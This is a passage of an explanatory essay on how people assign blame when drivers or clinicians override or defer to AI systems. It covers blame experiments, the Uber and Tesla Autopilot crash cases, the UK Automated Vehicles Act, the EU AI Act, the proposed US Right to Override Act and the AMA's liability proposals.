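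For a driver deciding whether to intervene, the more important comparison is between the blame each mistake would bring. The first study's regression estimates imply a blame rating of roughly 85 for a human who wrongly overrides the machine and 76 for one who fails to override it. In the second study, the figures are about 82 and 68. In the terms of the earlier calculation, the penalty for a harmful override, *k*, is somewhat larger than the penalty for harm after leaving the machine alone, *m*. The driver also shares more of the blame with the car after a missed intervention, when the car gets nearly 60 points, than after a wrong intervention, when it gets only about 20.

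*Plenty of blame to go around* (Copp, Cabell and Kemmelmeier, 2021) describes another experiment with a similar result, in which McManus and Rutchick (2019) told participants about an automated car in a situation where somebody was bound to die. Participants blamed an owner who could have overridden the car but did not about as much as the driver of an ordinary car, and they blamed an owner who did override it more.

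Awad and colleagues worry that drivers could learn from such reactions and train themselves to drive so that the blame for any crash falls on the machine, for instance by deliberately not trying to correct its mistakes. They compare this with a suspicion that judges in bail hearings may rely on risk scores to reduce their own blame if a released person commits a crime. But they present this behavior in drivers only as a possibility, and they did not observe anyone driving in any of their studies.

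### Drivers with little chance to intervene

A supervising driver may fail to intervene because they had no realistic chance to. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether people make allowances for this. They recruited 250 licensed drivers online and analysed the answers of the 238 who passed the attention checks.

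All participants read about Robyn, whose car had driven itself without trouble for a long time until it met a situation it could not handle and asked Robyn to take over at once. Robyn failed to do so, and the car crashed. In the story's five versions, Robyn was paying full attention, looking for a podcast, wondering what to have for dinner, reading the news on the car's screen, or daydreaming about a holiday. The researchers meant the podcast and the dinner as short distractions and the news and the holiday as long ones. They wanted to know whether a wandering mind would seem more forgivable than a deliberate distraction.

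Participants held Robyn responsible to a similar degree whether the distraction was deliberate or accidental, short or long, though they blamed an attentive Robyn somewhat less. The comparison of short and long distractions is a little doubtful, because the published summary of the holiday version describes Robyn as inattentive for only "a few seconds". On a 100-point scale, the estimated responsibility ratings from the model were about 65 points lower for the car than for Robyn, and about 56 points lower for the manufacturer.

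Participants rated Robyn as less aware of the road and less able to avoid the crash when she was distracted, but they did not hold her any less responsible or the manufacturer any more responsible. Beckers and colleagues consider this unreasonable because supervising an automated car for long periods makes drivers lose concentration, and even trained pilots struggle to monitor an autopilot for long.

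The paper's title describes crashes that drivers "cannot reasonably avoid", but participants may not have shared the researchers' judgment. The paper's estimates imply that participants rated Robyn's ability to take control at roughly 40 out of 100 when distracted and 75 when attentive. Someone who thinks Robyn had a fair chance of avoiding the crash can hold Robyn responsible for it without being inconsistent. A version in which the car gave half a second's warning would have tested the claim more directly.

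In experiments reported in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, 2024), people assigned more responsibility to a human who could in theory have taken control, even if that person lacked the time or ability to do so. The effect extended beyond driving. According to the American Council on Science and Health's *The Illusion of Control*, the scenarios also covered surgical robots, medical diagnosis and financial planning.

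These results suggest that being able to override a car can be a burden even to a driver who never does it. Yet Arnestad and colleagues found that participants still preferred a car with a manual mode, even when the car drove more efficiently by itself and the manual mode cost extra. Adding a manual mode may therefore please a carmaker's customers but also make them easier to blame.

The participants in the Robyn experiment also explained their ratings. Many argued that Robyn had chosen to use the car, should have known that it could fail and had a duty to supervise it. The few who mentioned that people are easily distracted and slow to react assigned Robyn less responsibility. A jury might also assign less responsibility to a driver who explained these limits, though the participants who raised them may already have been more sympathetic.

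### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish applied the metaphor to automated systems. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had limited control over it, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. The idea is similar to a liability sink in medicine, but it covers every kind of blame.

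Elish based the theory on past disasters. Avery (2022), in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, recounts one, the crash of Air France Flight 447 into the Atlantic in 2009. A faulty device caused the autopilot to disconnect, the pilots made a series of errors, and all 228 people on board died. Elish argued that both the public and the official report focused on the pilots and treated the faulty device as an afterthought. Avery finds the theory compelling but calls the evidence for it anecdotal. A company has an obvious motive to blame an operator, and a few famous disasters cannot show whether jurors with no stake in the matter would do the same.

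Avery tested this on people eligible for jury service in the United States. In the main driving experiment, 30 participants judged 16 accidents that happened after an automated car had told its driver to take over. The accidents differed in how much recent practice the driver had, how difficult the situation was, and how long the driver had been in control. Participants answered on a scale from 0, "definitely the human driver", to 100, "definitely the AI". The average was 12.5. It was about the same when the AI's developers replaced the AI on the scale, and 15.4 when the company that made the AI replaced it.

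Those averages support Elish less strongly than they seem to, because the scale's labels mix up certainty with the size of each party's share of the blame. A participant who was certain that the driver was at fault, but thought the AI was partly to blame, might still have answered close to zero. In some of the accidents, the driver had also been in control for half an hour or more, and it is reasonable to hold a driver responsible for a crash that late. Even so, the average was below 28 for all 16 accidents, including those that happened moments after the car handed over control.

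In a second experiment, on bail decisions, participants divided the fault equally when one human handed over to another, but put most of it on the human when an algorithm handed over to a human. This helps rule out the explanation that people always blame whoever acted last. Another of Avery's studies found that teaching people how difficult handovers are might partly correct the tendency to blame the human.

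Copp and colleagues, at the University of Nevada, Reno, let participants rate each party separately and got a less one-sided result. Their two studies, with 310 and 260 participants, used a scenario based on a fatal crash involving an Uber test car. In the scenario, a test driver named Kate was looking at her phone when her self-driving car killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road illegally. The researchers varied whether the car's maker required Kate to supervise the car.

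| Responsibility, from 0 to 100 | Study 1: driver | Study 1: company | Study 2: driver | Study 2: company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-driving mode off** | 74.2 | 39.5 | 65.5 | 34.1 |
| **Self-driving, supervision required** | 74.2 | 51.6 | 60.3 | 59.3 |
| **Self-driving, no supervision required** | 61.3 | 64.2 | 49.8 | 56.6 |

In the first study, participants held a driver who had to supervise the car exactly as responsible as one who was driving it herself, which fits the moral crumple zone. But they also held the company more responsible when supervision was compulsory than when Kate was driving, and participants in the second study held it almost as responsible as Kate when she had to supervise. In that case, about a third of participants in the first study and over half in the second wanted the company's chief executive to face criminal responsibility.

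Kate was also a poor example of a helpless operator, since she was looking at her phone. But participants still gave her about 61 points in one study and 50 in the other when the company had told drivers that the car needed no supervision. This is the stronger evidence for Elish's argument, because Kate then had no duty to watch the road.

Two more recent papers help to explain when the human gets the larger share of responsibility. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies about mistakes in processing bank loans, where it was unclear which of two teammates had caused the harm. Participants assigned a human 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person. They did so even when asked to imagine being that human, although people usually try to shift blame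 away from themselves. Participants saw the AI as less autonomous, as something that carries out instructions within limits set by others, and the researchers found that this accounted for the effect.

In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found no such bias. Their 628 participants judged cases from driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine each acted autonomously. Participants blamed whichever of them had broken a rule or norm, and blamed humans and machines equally for doing so. The more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

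The two findings are compatible if people blame the human more because they think the human is in charge. That reason disappears when neither the human nor the car supervises the other. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026), which surveyed fire crews, cites driving research that supports this reading. In that research, people held humans less responsible, but still partly responsible, as vehicles became more automated, in part because the humans seemed to have less control.

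A moral crumple zone therefore seems most likely where a person has formal authority over a machine but little practical ability to exercise it. Level 2 driving fits that description, and so does a hospital where clinicians must approve AI outputs they have no time to check. The theory explains little about wrong interventions. When a driver swerves a safe car into a pedestrian, there is no machine failure for the driver to take the blame for.

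### The Uber crash and the Tesla verdict

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. Copp and colleagues summarise the investigation. The car's sensors detected an object six seconds before impact but did not recognise it as a pedestrian. About 1.3 seconds before impact, the system determined that the car had to brake, but Uber had disabled the car's emergency braking and relied on the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to stop it. Vasquez had been streaming a television show and looking at her phone.

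Prosecutors decided within a year that Uber was not criminally liable. In 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

Vasquez looks like a moral crumple zone, since she alone was prosecuted even though Uber had chosen to switch off the car's automatic emergency braking. But she was paid to watch the road, and a driver who had been watching might have seen Herzberg in time, so she may have had more control than Elish's theory supposes. BBC Science Focus' *Human drivers should not be responsible for accidents caused by autonomous vehicles* describes giving students a version of the case that leaves out what the driver was doing and adds hints about human attention spans. About half of the students still blame the driver instead of the company.

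A Florida jury divided the responsibility in a later case. On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo at about 62 mph with Autopilot engaged. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The verdict in the resulting lawsuits, often called *Benavides v. Tesla*, came on 1 August 2025, according to *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Hanson Bridgett.

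Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. In a statement quoted in Ars Technica's *Tesla loses Autopilot wrongful death case in $329 million verdict*, the company said he was speeding and looking for a dropped phone, with his foot on the accelerator, "which overrode Autopilot". In Tesla's account, the override put the driver back in charge and made him responsible for what followed.

The jury accepted only part of this. It found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla owed more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The $329 million in Ars Technica's headline also includes McGee's share of the compensation. Fortune (2025) reported that McGee had settled separately with the Benavides family and Angulo, and had admitted that it was wrong to be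 distracted by the phone.

Tesla asked for a new trial or a smaller award. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The publication expected Tesla to appeal.

McGee's foot mechanically overrode the car's speed control while he was searching for a phone, but there is no sign that he disagreed with how the car was driving. He did not decide to override it, so he cannot have had a justification for doing so. He also failed to brake, which is much closer to a missed intervention. A data log showing only a pressed accelerator would look the same if a driver had deliberately sped up to escape a truck.

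The verdict partly conflicts with the idea of a moral crumple zone. The jury put two-thirds of the responsibility on the driver, as Elish might have predicted, but it also punished the manufacturer heavily. Marquette University Law School regards the verdict as a warning that blaming the driver may not work with juries. One verdict cannot settle that, especially since the plaintiffs also argued that the name "Autopilot" was misleading. A jury might treat a company that had advertised more cautiously quite differently.

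### When responsibility returns to the driver

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat of a car that the government has authorised as self-driving is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives while the self-driving feature is engaged. The Act calls this person the "user-in-charge". The user-in-charge becomes responsible for the driving again when they take control, or if the car asks them to take over and the time it allows runs out. They remain responsible for other matters, such as insurance. In 2025 the government said it planned to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

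The immunity does not cover ordinary driver assistance. According to Tesla's British website, as quoted by BBC Science Focus, Autopilot's features "do not make the vehicle autonomous", so a driver who uses them must still supervise the car and is responsible for its driving.

Under the Act, a user-in-charge does not have to watch for the car's mistakes, so failing to intervene is normally not an offence unless the car has prompted them to take over. This addresses the complaint by Beckers and colleagues that people expect too much of drivers who have been supervising a machine. BBC Science Focus also supports not holding the driver responsible, because this gives companies a strong incentive to make their cars safe before selling them.

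But the Act also treats overriding the car very differently from leaving it alone. Suppose a user-in-charge thinks the car has not detected a cyclist. If they do nothing and the car hits the cyclist, they are immune. If they grab the wheel, they become the driver, and a prosecutor can ask whether they drove as a careful and competent person would have in that emergency. In the earlier calculation, *m* would be close to zero for criminal penalties while *k* would not. A person who cared only about avoiding prosecution would never touch the wheel unless the car signalled them to take over.

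Few people are likely to weigh penalties with a cyclist in front of them. They may not know the law, and most would want to avoid hurting someone. The difference in penalties might matter more in less urgent moments, such as when a car follows a lorry slightly too closely and its user wonders whether to take over. The difference may also be deliberate and sensible, if people who have not been watching the road usually make things worse when they intervene.

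After a crash, investigators need to know whether the driver or the system was in control. United Nations Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver having to watch the road. It requires the car to record when the system was switched on or off, when the system prompted the driver to take over, and when the driver overrode it by steering, braking or accelerating. Each entry has a date and a time, accurate to about a second.

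The regulation also requires a reason for each entry where there is one, but this means a technical cause, such as pressure on the brake. It does not require anyone to ask drivers why they braked. An explanation recorded on a hospital's override form, by contrast, may be meaningless or untrue. The car's record is more reliable about what the driver did and when, but it does not show what the driver saw or believed.

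Avery describes a proposal by the legal scholar Bryan Casey to let such records largely settle who was at fault. The records would be strong evidence that a driver ignored a takeover request for ten seconds, but much weaker evidence of whether an override was reasonable, because that depends on whether the driver had good grounds to think the car was about to make a mistake. If the override prevented a crash, the record may show only a sudden swerve on an empty road.

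### A decision in seconds

At 62 mph, a car travels about 28 metres every second. The Uber system determined 1.3 seconds before the impact that it had to brake. That is enough time for a driver to react, but not to consider how a lawyer would describe the reaction.

The endocrinologist in the thyroid case has time to do that, and can record a reason before anyone knows whether the AI was right. Doctors write much of the record that others will use to judge their decisions, though the hospital's software may add the AI's output. A driver's explanation after a crash can sound like an excuse, and the car's manufacturer may hold the data that would support or contradict it.

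Drivers can prepare one kind of justification before a journey by setting a rule, such as switching the automation off in heavy rain or near roadworks. If fear of blame changes how people drive, it may mostly affect these earlier decisions about whether to use the automation at all. The participants who blamed Robyn for choosing such a car would presumably approve of a driver who relied on it selectively.

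There is very little evidence that drivers feel pressure to justify an override at the moment of acting. The blame experiments asked observers to judge a fictional driver afterwards. George and colleagues studied people at the wheel and asked after each drive how responsible, safe and in control they had felt, but not whether they had worried about explaining an intervention. Drivers complained that they felt less in control when the car resisted their steering or seemed to pull in a different direction. These findings are preliminary because the study had 24 young participants and involved no real danger.

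This does not prove that drivers feel no such pressure. A simulator has no injured pedestrians, insurers or police, and hardly anyone in one would expect to be questioned. But when a driver fails to override a car, the simplest explanation is usually that they were not paying attention or did not realise in time that something was wrong. Both are much closer to automation bias than to conscious deference.

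Observers' reactions match those in medicine more closely. People judged a driver who wrongly overrode a car a little more harshly than one who wrongly left it alone, much as mock jurors judged a radiologist more harshly for missing a bleed that an AI had flagged. The drivers in the experiments had no paperwork to fill in and no time to deliberate, so neither factor can fully explain why people judged mistaken overrides more harshly. The comparison is loose, because the driver who overrode the car also steered into someone, and people may condemn a harmful action more than a harmful failure to act.

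Delivery work might show whether drivers behave more like clinicians when they have more time. A driver using route-planning software, such as ORION at the parcel company UPS, can think for a minute before leaving the recommended route. The driver may know about a closed road or a customer who is never home before noon, and a manager who sees the detour on a screen can ask about it the same day. This is much more like a doctor's situation than an emergency swerve is. But there is little good evidence on how often firms demand that drivers explain detours, or on whether drivers follow routes they know are worse to avoid having to explain.

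## Law, professional guidance and proposed protections for clinicians

Clinicians who told interviewers that they feared having to defend an override could rarely point to a rule requiring them to explain it. As of December 2026, the United States, Britain and the European Union appear to have no general law or regulator's rule requiring clinicians to record why they departed from an AI's recommendation. Clinicians do have broader duties to keep records, and some professional guidance goes beyond those duties.

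### Binding duties and advice

Doctors have to record their decisions whether or not they use AI. US federal rules require hospitals that take part in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, to keep records that support each patient's diagnosis. In Britain, the GMC's *Good medical practice* tells doctors to keep clear and accurate records, which should usually include the clinical findings and any decision, even a decision to do nothing. Under Germany's civil code, a court presumes that a doctor did not take an important and medically necessary measure if the doctor did not record it.

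In the thyroid case, the endocrinologist could meet duties like these by writing that the nodule was smooth and full of fluid, with no solid part. The note would not have to mention the AI. But if the hospital's software had stored the AI's flag, a note that left it out could make it look as if the endocrinologist had never seen it, so doctors have a practical reason to respond to such flags in writing.

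A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 1188, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates and tell patients about its use, but does not require them to give a reason for disagreeing with it. The duty to tell patients may still add to the pressure to justify overriding the AI, because a doctor in Texas could not lawfully avoid an awkward conversation by not mentioning the AI, as one Shared CAIRE doctor did.

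Explicit requests for clinicians to justify overriding AI come from guidance. The Federation of State Medical Boards' nonbinding 2024 report calls for physicians to give a reason when they depart from an AI's recommendation. *Ethical and legal challenges of integrating artificial intelligence into paediatric surgery*, an article on British practice, advises clinicians to document their reasons for accepting a recommendation as well as for overriding one. A doctor who ignores such advice breaks no rule, but an expert witness could cite it as evidence of what careful doctors do, and if enough doctors follow it, it could become part of the standard of care.

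If clinicians had to write an equally demanding note whether they followed or overrode the AI, the burden of explaining (*d*) would cancel out of the earlier calculation, removing one of its distortions. Any difference between the penalties for harm after overriding the AI and after following it would remain.

Explaining each agreement with an AI would take time. A radiologist who agrees with it on 90 scans a day would have 90 more notes to write, and could soon start pasting the same sentence into each, much as the doctors in Riyadh typed nonsense to dismiss drug warnings. A short reason, such as the feature on the scan that matches the AI's flag, might be manageable.

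### What an English court would ask

English courts start from the Bolam test. In the 1997 case of Bolitho, the House of Lords added that the medical opinion supporting a doctor's conduct must stand up to logical analysis. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, has published a non-binding statement to guide lawyers and courts on how existing law applies to harm caused by AI. According to the law firm Clyde & Co's commentary, *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the Bolam test still applies.

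Another law firm, Mills & Reeve, expects courts to ask whether the decision to rely on the AI or reject it was logical. If courts keep to that test, clinicians will need no better reason to override the AI than to agree with it, although mock jurors have tended to judge some overrides more harshly.

It is harder to say whether an AI's accuracy could oblige doctors to use it. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that better statistical performance alone cannot create such a duty, which should depend on whether an institution has endorsed the tool and whether the tool is transparent enough. The article on paediatric surgery similarly suggests that failing to use a validated tool may become negligent once the tool has both proved superior and been endorsed. Neither argument would require doctors to follow the tool's recommendation, since an endocrinologist who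 runs a scan through the tool, considers its flag and disagrees has still used it.

The patient also has the burden of proof in a negligence case, so in principle the endocrinologist does not have to justify skipping the biopsy until the patient produces evidence that doing so was careless. But the AI's flag may be the first piece of that evidence, and a doctor who cannot explain overriding it risks losing the case.

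### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes most diagnostic AI sold as a medical device. It requires the companies that supply these systems to design each one so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output and stop it. Those people must also be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The Act qualifies all these requirements with the words "as appropriate and proportionate".

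Article 26 separately requires the hospital that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The hospital must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Like the records from an automated car, these logs can show what happened without showing why a person acted as they did.

Neither article requires a clinician to give a reason for an override, or forbids a hospital from demanding one. Neither protects clinicians from discipline or lawsuits for overriding a system. Article 14 requires suppliers to help users stay aware of automation bias, but it has no equivalent provision for users who consciously defer to the system. A system with a working "reject" button can comply fully even if everyone is afraid to press it.

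Under Article 86 of the Act, people significantly affected by a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems have a right to an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers uses such as emergency triage but not most diagnostic devices. Because it concerns decisions based on the AI's output, it applies more clearly to a doctor who followed a triage score than to one who rejected it. This is one of the few rules that might require more explanation for agreeing with an AI than for overriding it.

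Clinicians will have to wait for most of these provisions. Under the Act as passed in 2024, they were to apply to listed uses such as triage from 2 August 2026 and to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Commission had also proposed in December 2025 that the high-risk requirements should no longer apply directly to medical devices. If that proposal became law, Article 14 might apply to most hospital AI only through later rules on medical devices.

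### Claims so far

Claims involving AI may be hard to count in England, where NHS Resolution handles negligence claims against the NHS. *Equipment malfunction, Problems with Medical Records, or Lack of Facilities (FOI_7730)* records a freedom of information request to NHS Resolution for the number of claims in which software or AI was a primary cause. NHS Resolution filed the request under the three broad categories in the title, none of them specific to AI. Even an exact count would not show how often patients sue over overrides, because it could include claims about a doctor who followed a wrong recommendation, a doctor who rejected a correct one, or software that put an error in the notes.

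Few court decisions in the United States bear on the question. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describes a wrongful death case in Alabama about a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer was not held liable because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The ruling concerned the developer's responsibility, so it gives little guidance on how a court would treat a doctor who rejected a tool's advice. But it does show how a company can defend itself with a contract that leaves the final decision to doctors.

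### The liability sink and the case against it

Lawton and colleagues argue that when an AI recommends a treatment and a clinician only accepts or rejects it, the clinician's job shrinks to a "sense check" on a machine whose workings they cannot see. The clinician still makes the final decision, so an injured patient's simplest legal claim is that the clinician was negligent, while suing the developer is harder. The clinician may then become a "liability sink", bearing legal responsibility for the AI's errors.

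The Medical Protection Society (MPS), which defends doctors against claims, made a similar case in a June 2026 report. According to New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI*, the MPS faults British product liability law for not clearly defining AI systems as products. That law lets an injured person claim against a manufacturer for a defect without proving carelessness. If it does not cover AI, the clinician is an easier target for a claim. The MPS has a financial interest in moving liability away from doctors, but the legal gap it describes is real. eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors* reports that the health department promised to review the recommendations and that NHS Resolution is drafting guidelines on AI liability.

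The EU has partly addressed the same gap. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement a revised Product Liability Directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. A patient harmed by a defective tool will then have a clearer claim against its maker, but will still be able to sue the clinician.

One reply to Lawton and colleagues is that clinicians have always been responsible for the tools they use. *The future of artificial intelligence in medicine*, an article on Canadian law, lends this some support by describing AI as largely a tool in its current uses and suggesting that courts can draw on past cases about other medical technologies. Negligence law does not normally hold a doctor responsible for every fault in a device. Relying on a heart monitor with a hidden defect is usually not careless, though it may well be if the reading is clearly absurd. By the same principle,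 clinicians would be liable only for AI errors that a careful colleague would have caught.

This reply is sound on the legal principle, but it exposes a different problem, which *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* identifies. Clinicians are unlikely to notice most of an AI's errors, especially if their employer has told them that it performs better than they do. If even experienced doctors would have missed the error, a patient will find it very difficult to prove that this doctor was negligent. The doctor would then not be liable, and the patient would get no compensation. The article calls it a "legal fiction" that such systems are only ever advisory, and argues for compensating patients without requiring them to prove that anyone was at fault.

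The comparison with older tools is also weakened by a difference that Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*: a laboratory analyser or a monitor supplies data for the clinician to interpret, while an AI supplies an interpretation or a diagnostic suggestion. A doctor who distrusts a potassium result can send another blood sample, but may have no comparable way to check an AI's opinion of a nodule, because running the same image through the same software would probably give the same answer.

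NHS clinicians rarely pay compensation themselves. NHS Resolution states that all clinicians using AI for care, diagnosis or treatment owe the patient a duty of care, and that its indemnity schemes cover negligence claims. Clyde & Co add that NHS trusts using AI have a non-delegable duty of care, which a trust cannot escape by giving the work to somebody else. An NHS doctor who overrides an AI and harms a patient therefore has less to fear from damages than from the investigation, a referral to the GMC and the loss of colleagues' trust. The doctor may still take most of the blame, but the term "liability sink" is a poor description of someone who rarely has to pay the damages.

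### Giving information without a recommendation

The main remedy that Lawton and colleagues propose is for tools to supply information, at least for now, without recommending a treatment.

In the thyroid case, the tool might report a 30% chance of cancer without recommending anything. If the endocrinologist decided against a biopsy, a lawyer would have no rejected recommendation to show a court. The lawyer could still ask why the endocrinologist accepted a 30% risk, but that is a fairer question because it concerns the patient and a decision the endocrinologist should be able to explain anyway. If the tool reported a 95% chance, however, the endocrinologist would have hardly more room to disagree than if it had recommended a biopsy.

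This remedy could lead to worse treatment if recommendations help doctors choose better, as the simulated trauma cases hinted they might. Their other proposal, a written policy on what clinicians should do when they disagree with an AI, carries less clinical risk and could apply to any tool. For instance, a hospital might decide that a clinician who considers a flag and records a clinical reason for overriding it has met its expectations, whatever the outcome. That would settle the matter with the employer, but a court could consider the policy without having to accept it.

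### The Right to Override Act

Two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, introduced the *Right to Override Act* in the U.S. Senate on 9 October 2025. The bill defines an override as "making a decision contrary to" an AI system's output. It would cover licensed professionals in hospitals, clinics, schools and private homes, and those who decide for health insurers whether to pay for treatment. Its definition of AI is broad enough to include software that follows fixed rules from clinical guidelines, so it would apply to many of the drug alerts and prescribing prompts that hospitals have used for years.

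Employers would have to adopt a policy that lets a professional override an output "in a timely manner" when the professional judges, at the time and within their scope of practice, that the override is appropriate for the patient. The policy would also have to allow timely overrides that are necessary to comply with the law, including civil rights law, as when a tool's output is biased against a group of patients.

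The first condition is much easier to meet than the state medical boards' test, which depends on the standard of care. Under the bill, the endocrinologist could skip the biopsy simply because leaving the nodule alone seemed better for this patient. The bill would neither require a written reason nor forbid an employer to ask for one, though a time-consuming form might prevent a timely override.

The bill would also restrict "override data", meaning any data about whether professionals follow AI outputs. Employers could not share such data about a named professional, or about a group small enough that others could identify its members. They could share it when telling a patient about a decision in their care, and in legal proceedings over malpractice, negligence or a breach of the law. They could still review how well the AI performs.

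These limits would make it harder for a manager to circulate a list of the doctors who disagree with the software most often. They might also hinder useful feedback. The bill does not define "sharing", so it is unclear whether a hospital could show a radiologist their own record of correct and mistaken overrides, or let a senior colleague review it. Read literally, the ban might also cover the antibiotic prompt that copies a doctor's reason into the patient's record for other clinicians to read. Congress could avoid both problems by exempting ordinary clinical notes and feedback to the professional concerned.

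The strongest part of the bill is its ban on retaliation, which would prevent employers from punishing a professional for an override that met the bill's conditions. Forbidden punishments would include dismissal, demotion, worse shifts, a poor performance review and the loss of the right to admit patients. A separate clause would protect people who complain about violations or discuss them with a co-worker.

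Under the bill, the Department of Labor could fine an employer up to $76,987 for a violation and up to $769,870 for a repeat violation. Professionals could also sue, and a court could award up to three times their losses and order temporary reinstatement during the case. For complaints to the department, the bill uses the rules of proof from an aviation whistleblower law. A worker has to show that the override contributed to the punishment. The employer then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the override, which matters because an employer can nearly always find another reason for a bad review.

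These protections could matter most to nurses, some of whom describe carrying risk without authority. But the bill protects decisions within a professional's scope of practice, and a nurse who thinks a doctor is wrong to follow an AI's recommendation may not have the authority to override it.

The bill explicitly does not protect professionals from malpractice or negligence claims over care provided through an override. Because of the exception for legal proceedings, data on a professional's overrides could also be disclosed in the lawsuit. A patient's lawyer could use the data to show a long history of ignored warnings, and the professional could use it to show a good record.

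On 30 August 2026, LegiScan's tracking page, *Right to Override Act* (2025), listed three Democratic sponsors and showed the bill in the Senate's health committee, with no action since the day it was introduced. Unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and a senator will have to reintroduce it.

### The American Medical Association's proposals

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, has focused on the courts. In June 2026, it adopted policies holding that AI should assist physicians and remain under their oversight. In October, it published a framework for dividing responsibility when AI causes harm. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the framework gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. The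 AMA argues that nobody should expect physicians to serve as a safeguard against AI harming patients when they have little control over how others build and install it.

*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, in which a customer agrees to cover some of the vendor's legal costs or losses. A hospital that signs one can end up paying for a defect in the vendor's software.

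In November, the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. According to Bettelheim, the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires the use of a particular product and that product makes a harmful error, the AMA wants the organisation that required it to bear responsibility.

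The two policies are in some tension, because the AMA wants physicians to have final authority over AI and also wants to limit their liability for what happens when they use it. The AMA can answer that physicians with authority over a decision don't necessarily control the data behind a recommendation. Its own example is an AI that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, which the physician may be unable to check. That is a fair reason to protect a physician who was misled, but it doesn't help one who suspected that the recommendation was wrong and overrode it.

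How much the proposed shield would protect doctors who override a recommendation depends on the meaning of "as intended". A doctor who considers a recommendation and rejects it has arguably used a decision-support tool as intended. But a legislature or a court could limit the shield to harm caused by the AI's own error, which would leave out a doctor who wrongly rejected correct advice.

Legal protection only for doctors who follow an AI could make conscious deference more tempting. If, in the earlier calculation, the penalty for a harmful override (*k*) and the penalty for harm after following the AI (*m*) are both 1, and explaining adds no burden, a clinician overrides the AI whenever they are more than 50% confident in their own option. If a new law cuts *m* to zero and leaves *k* at 1, the threshold rises to about 67%. A clinician who is 60% sure that the AI is wrong would then follow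 it.

Legislators may not adopt the AMA's position unchanged. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how AI systems perform, while the device makers' trade group, AdvaMed, opposes monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that US courts are already concluding that companies which design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. If that continues, the courts could bring about some of the change the AMA wants without new legislation.

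### Pressure from employers, courts and patients

Each measure would reduce the pressure to justify an override from some sources and leave others untouched.

| Measure | Employer | Court | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Article 14 and the hospital's duties under the EU AI Act** | Some relief, because the hospital must give overseers authority | None | None |
| **Recording reasons for both agreement and override** | Some relief, if the employer expects the same of everyone | Possible relief, but untested | Little |
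| **AI that gives information without a recommendation** | Some relief | Some relief, though a risk score remains in the record | Some relief |
| **Right to Override Act** | Strong relief | None | None |
| **AMA's liability shield** | Little | Strong relief if it covers overrides, added pressure if it covers only agreement | None |
| **Treating AI as a product** | None | Some relief, because the patient can also sue the maker | None |
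| **No-fault compensation** | Little | Strong relief, if it replaces lawsuits | Little |

Measures that change how a court hears a case, such as telling jurors an AI's error rate or having clinicians read a scan before seeing the AI's result, would also mainly reduce the pressure from lawsuits.

Most doctors face questions from an employer more often than lawsuits, so the Right to Override Act might change daily practice more than one would expect from a law that doesn't address malpractice. It would help a great deal if a hospital doctor defers to AI out of worry about a performance review, but almost not at all if a doctor who owns their practice defers out of worry about being sued.

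Patients' reactions are the hardest to change by law. The patient representatives in the Shared CAIRE project wondered why a hospital would have an AI that its doctors did not follow, and a ban on retaliation does not address that question. A doctor might do better to explain, before using the tool, that it gives a second reading and is sometimes wrong. The patient would then have reason to expect occasional disagreements, and the doctor would have less to explain when one occurred.
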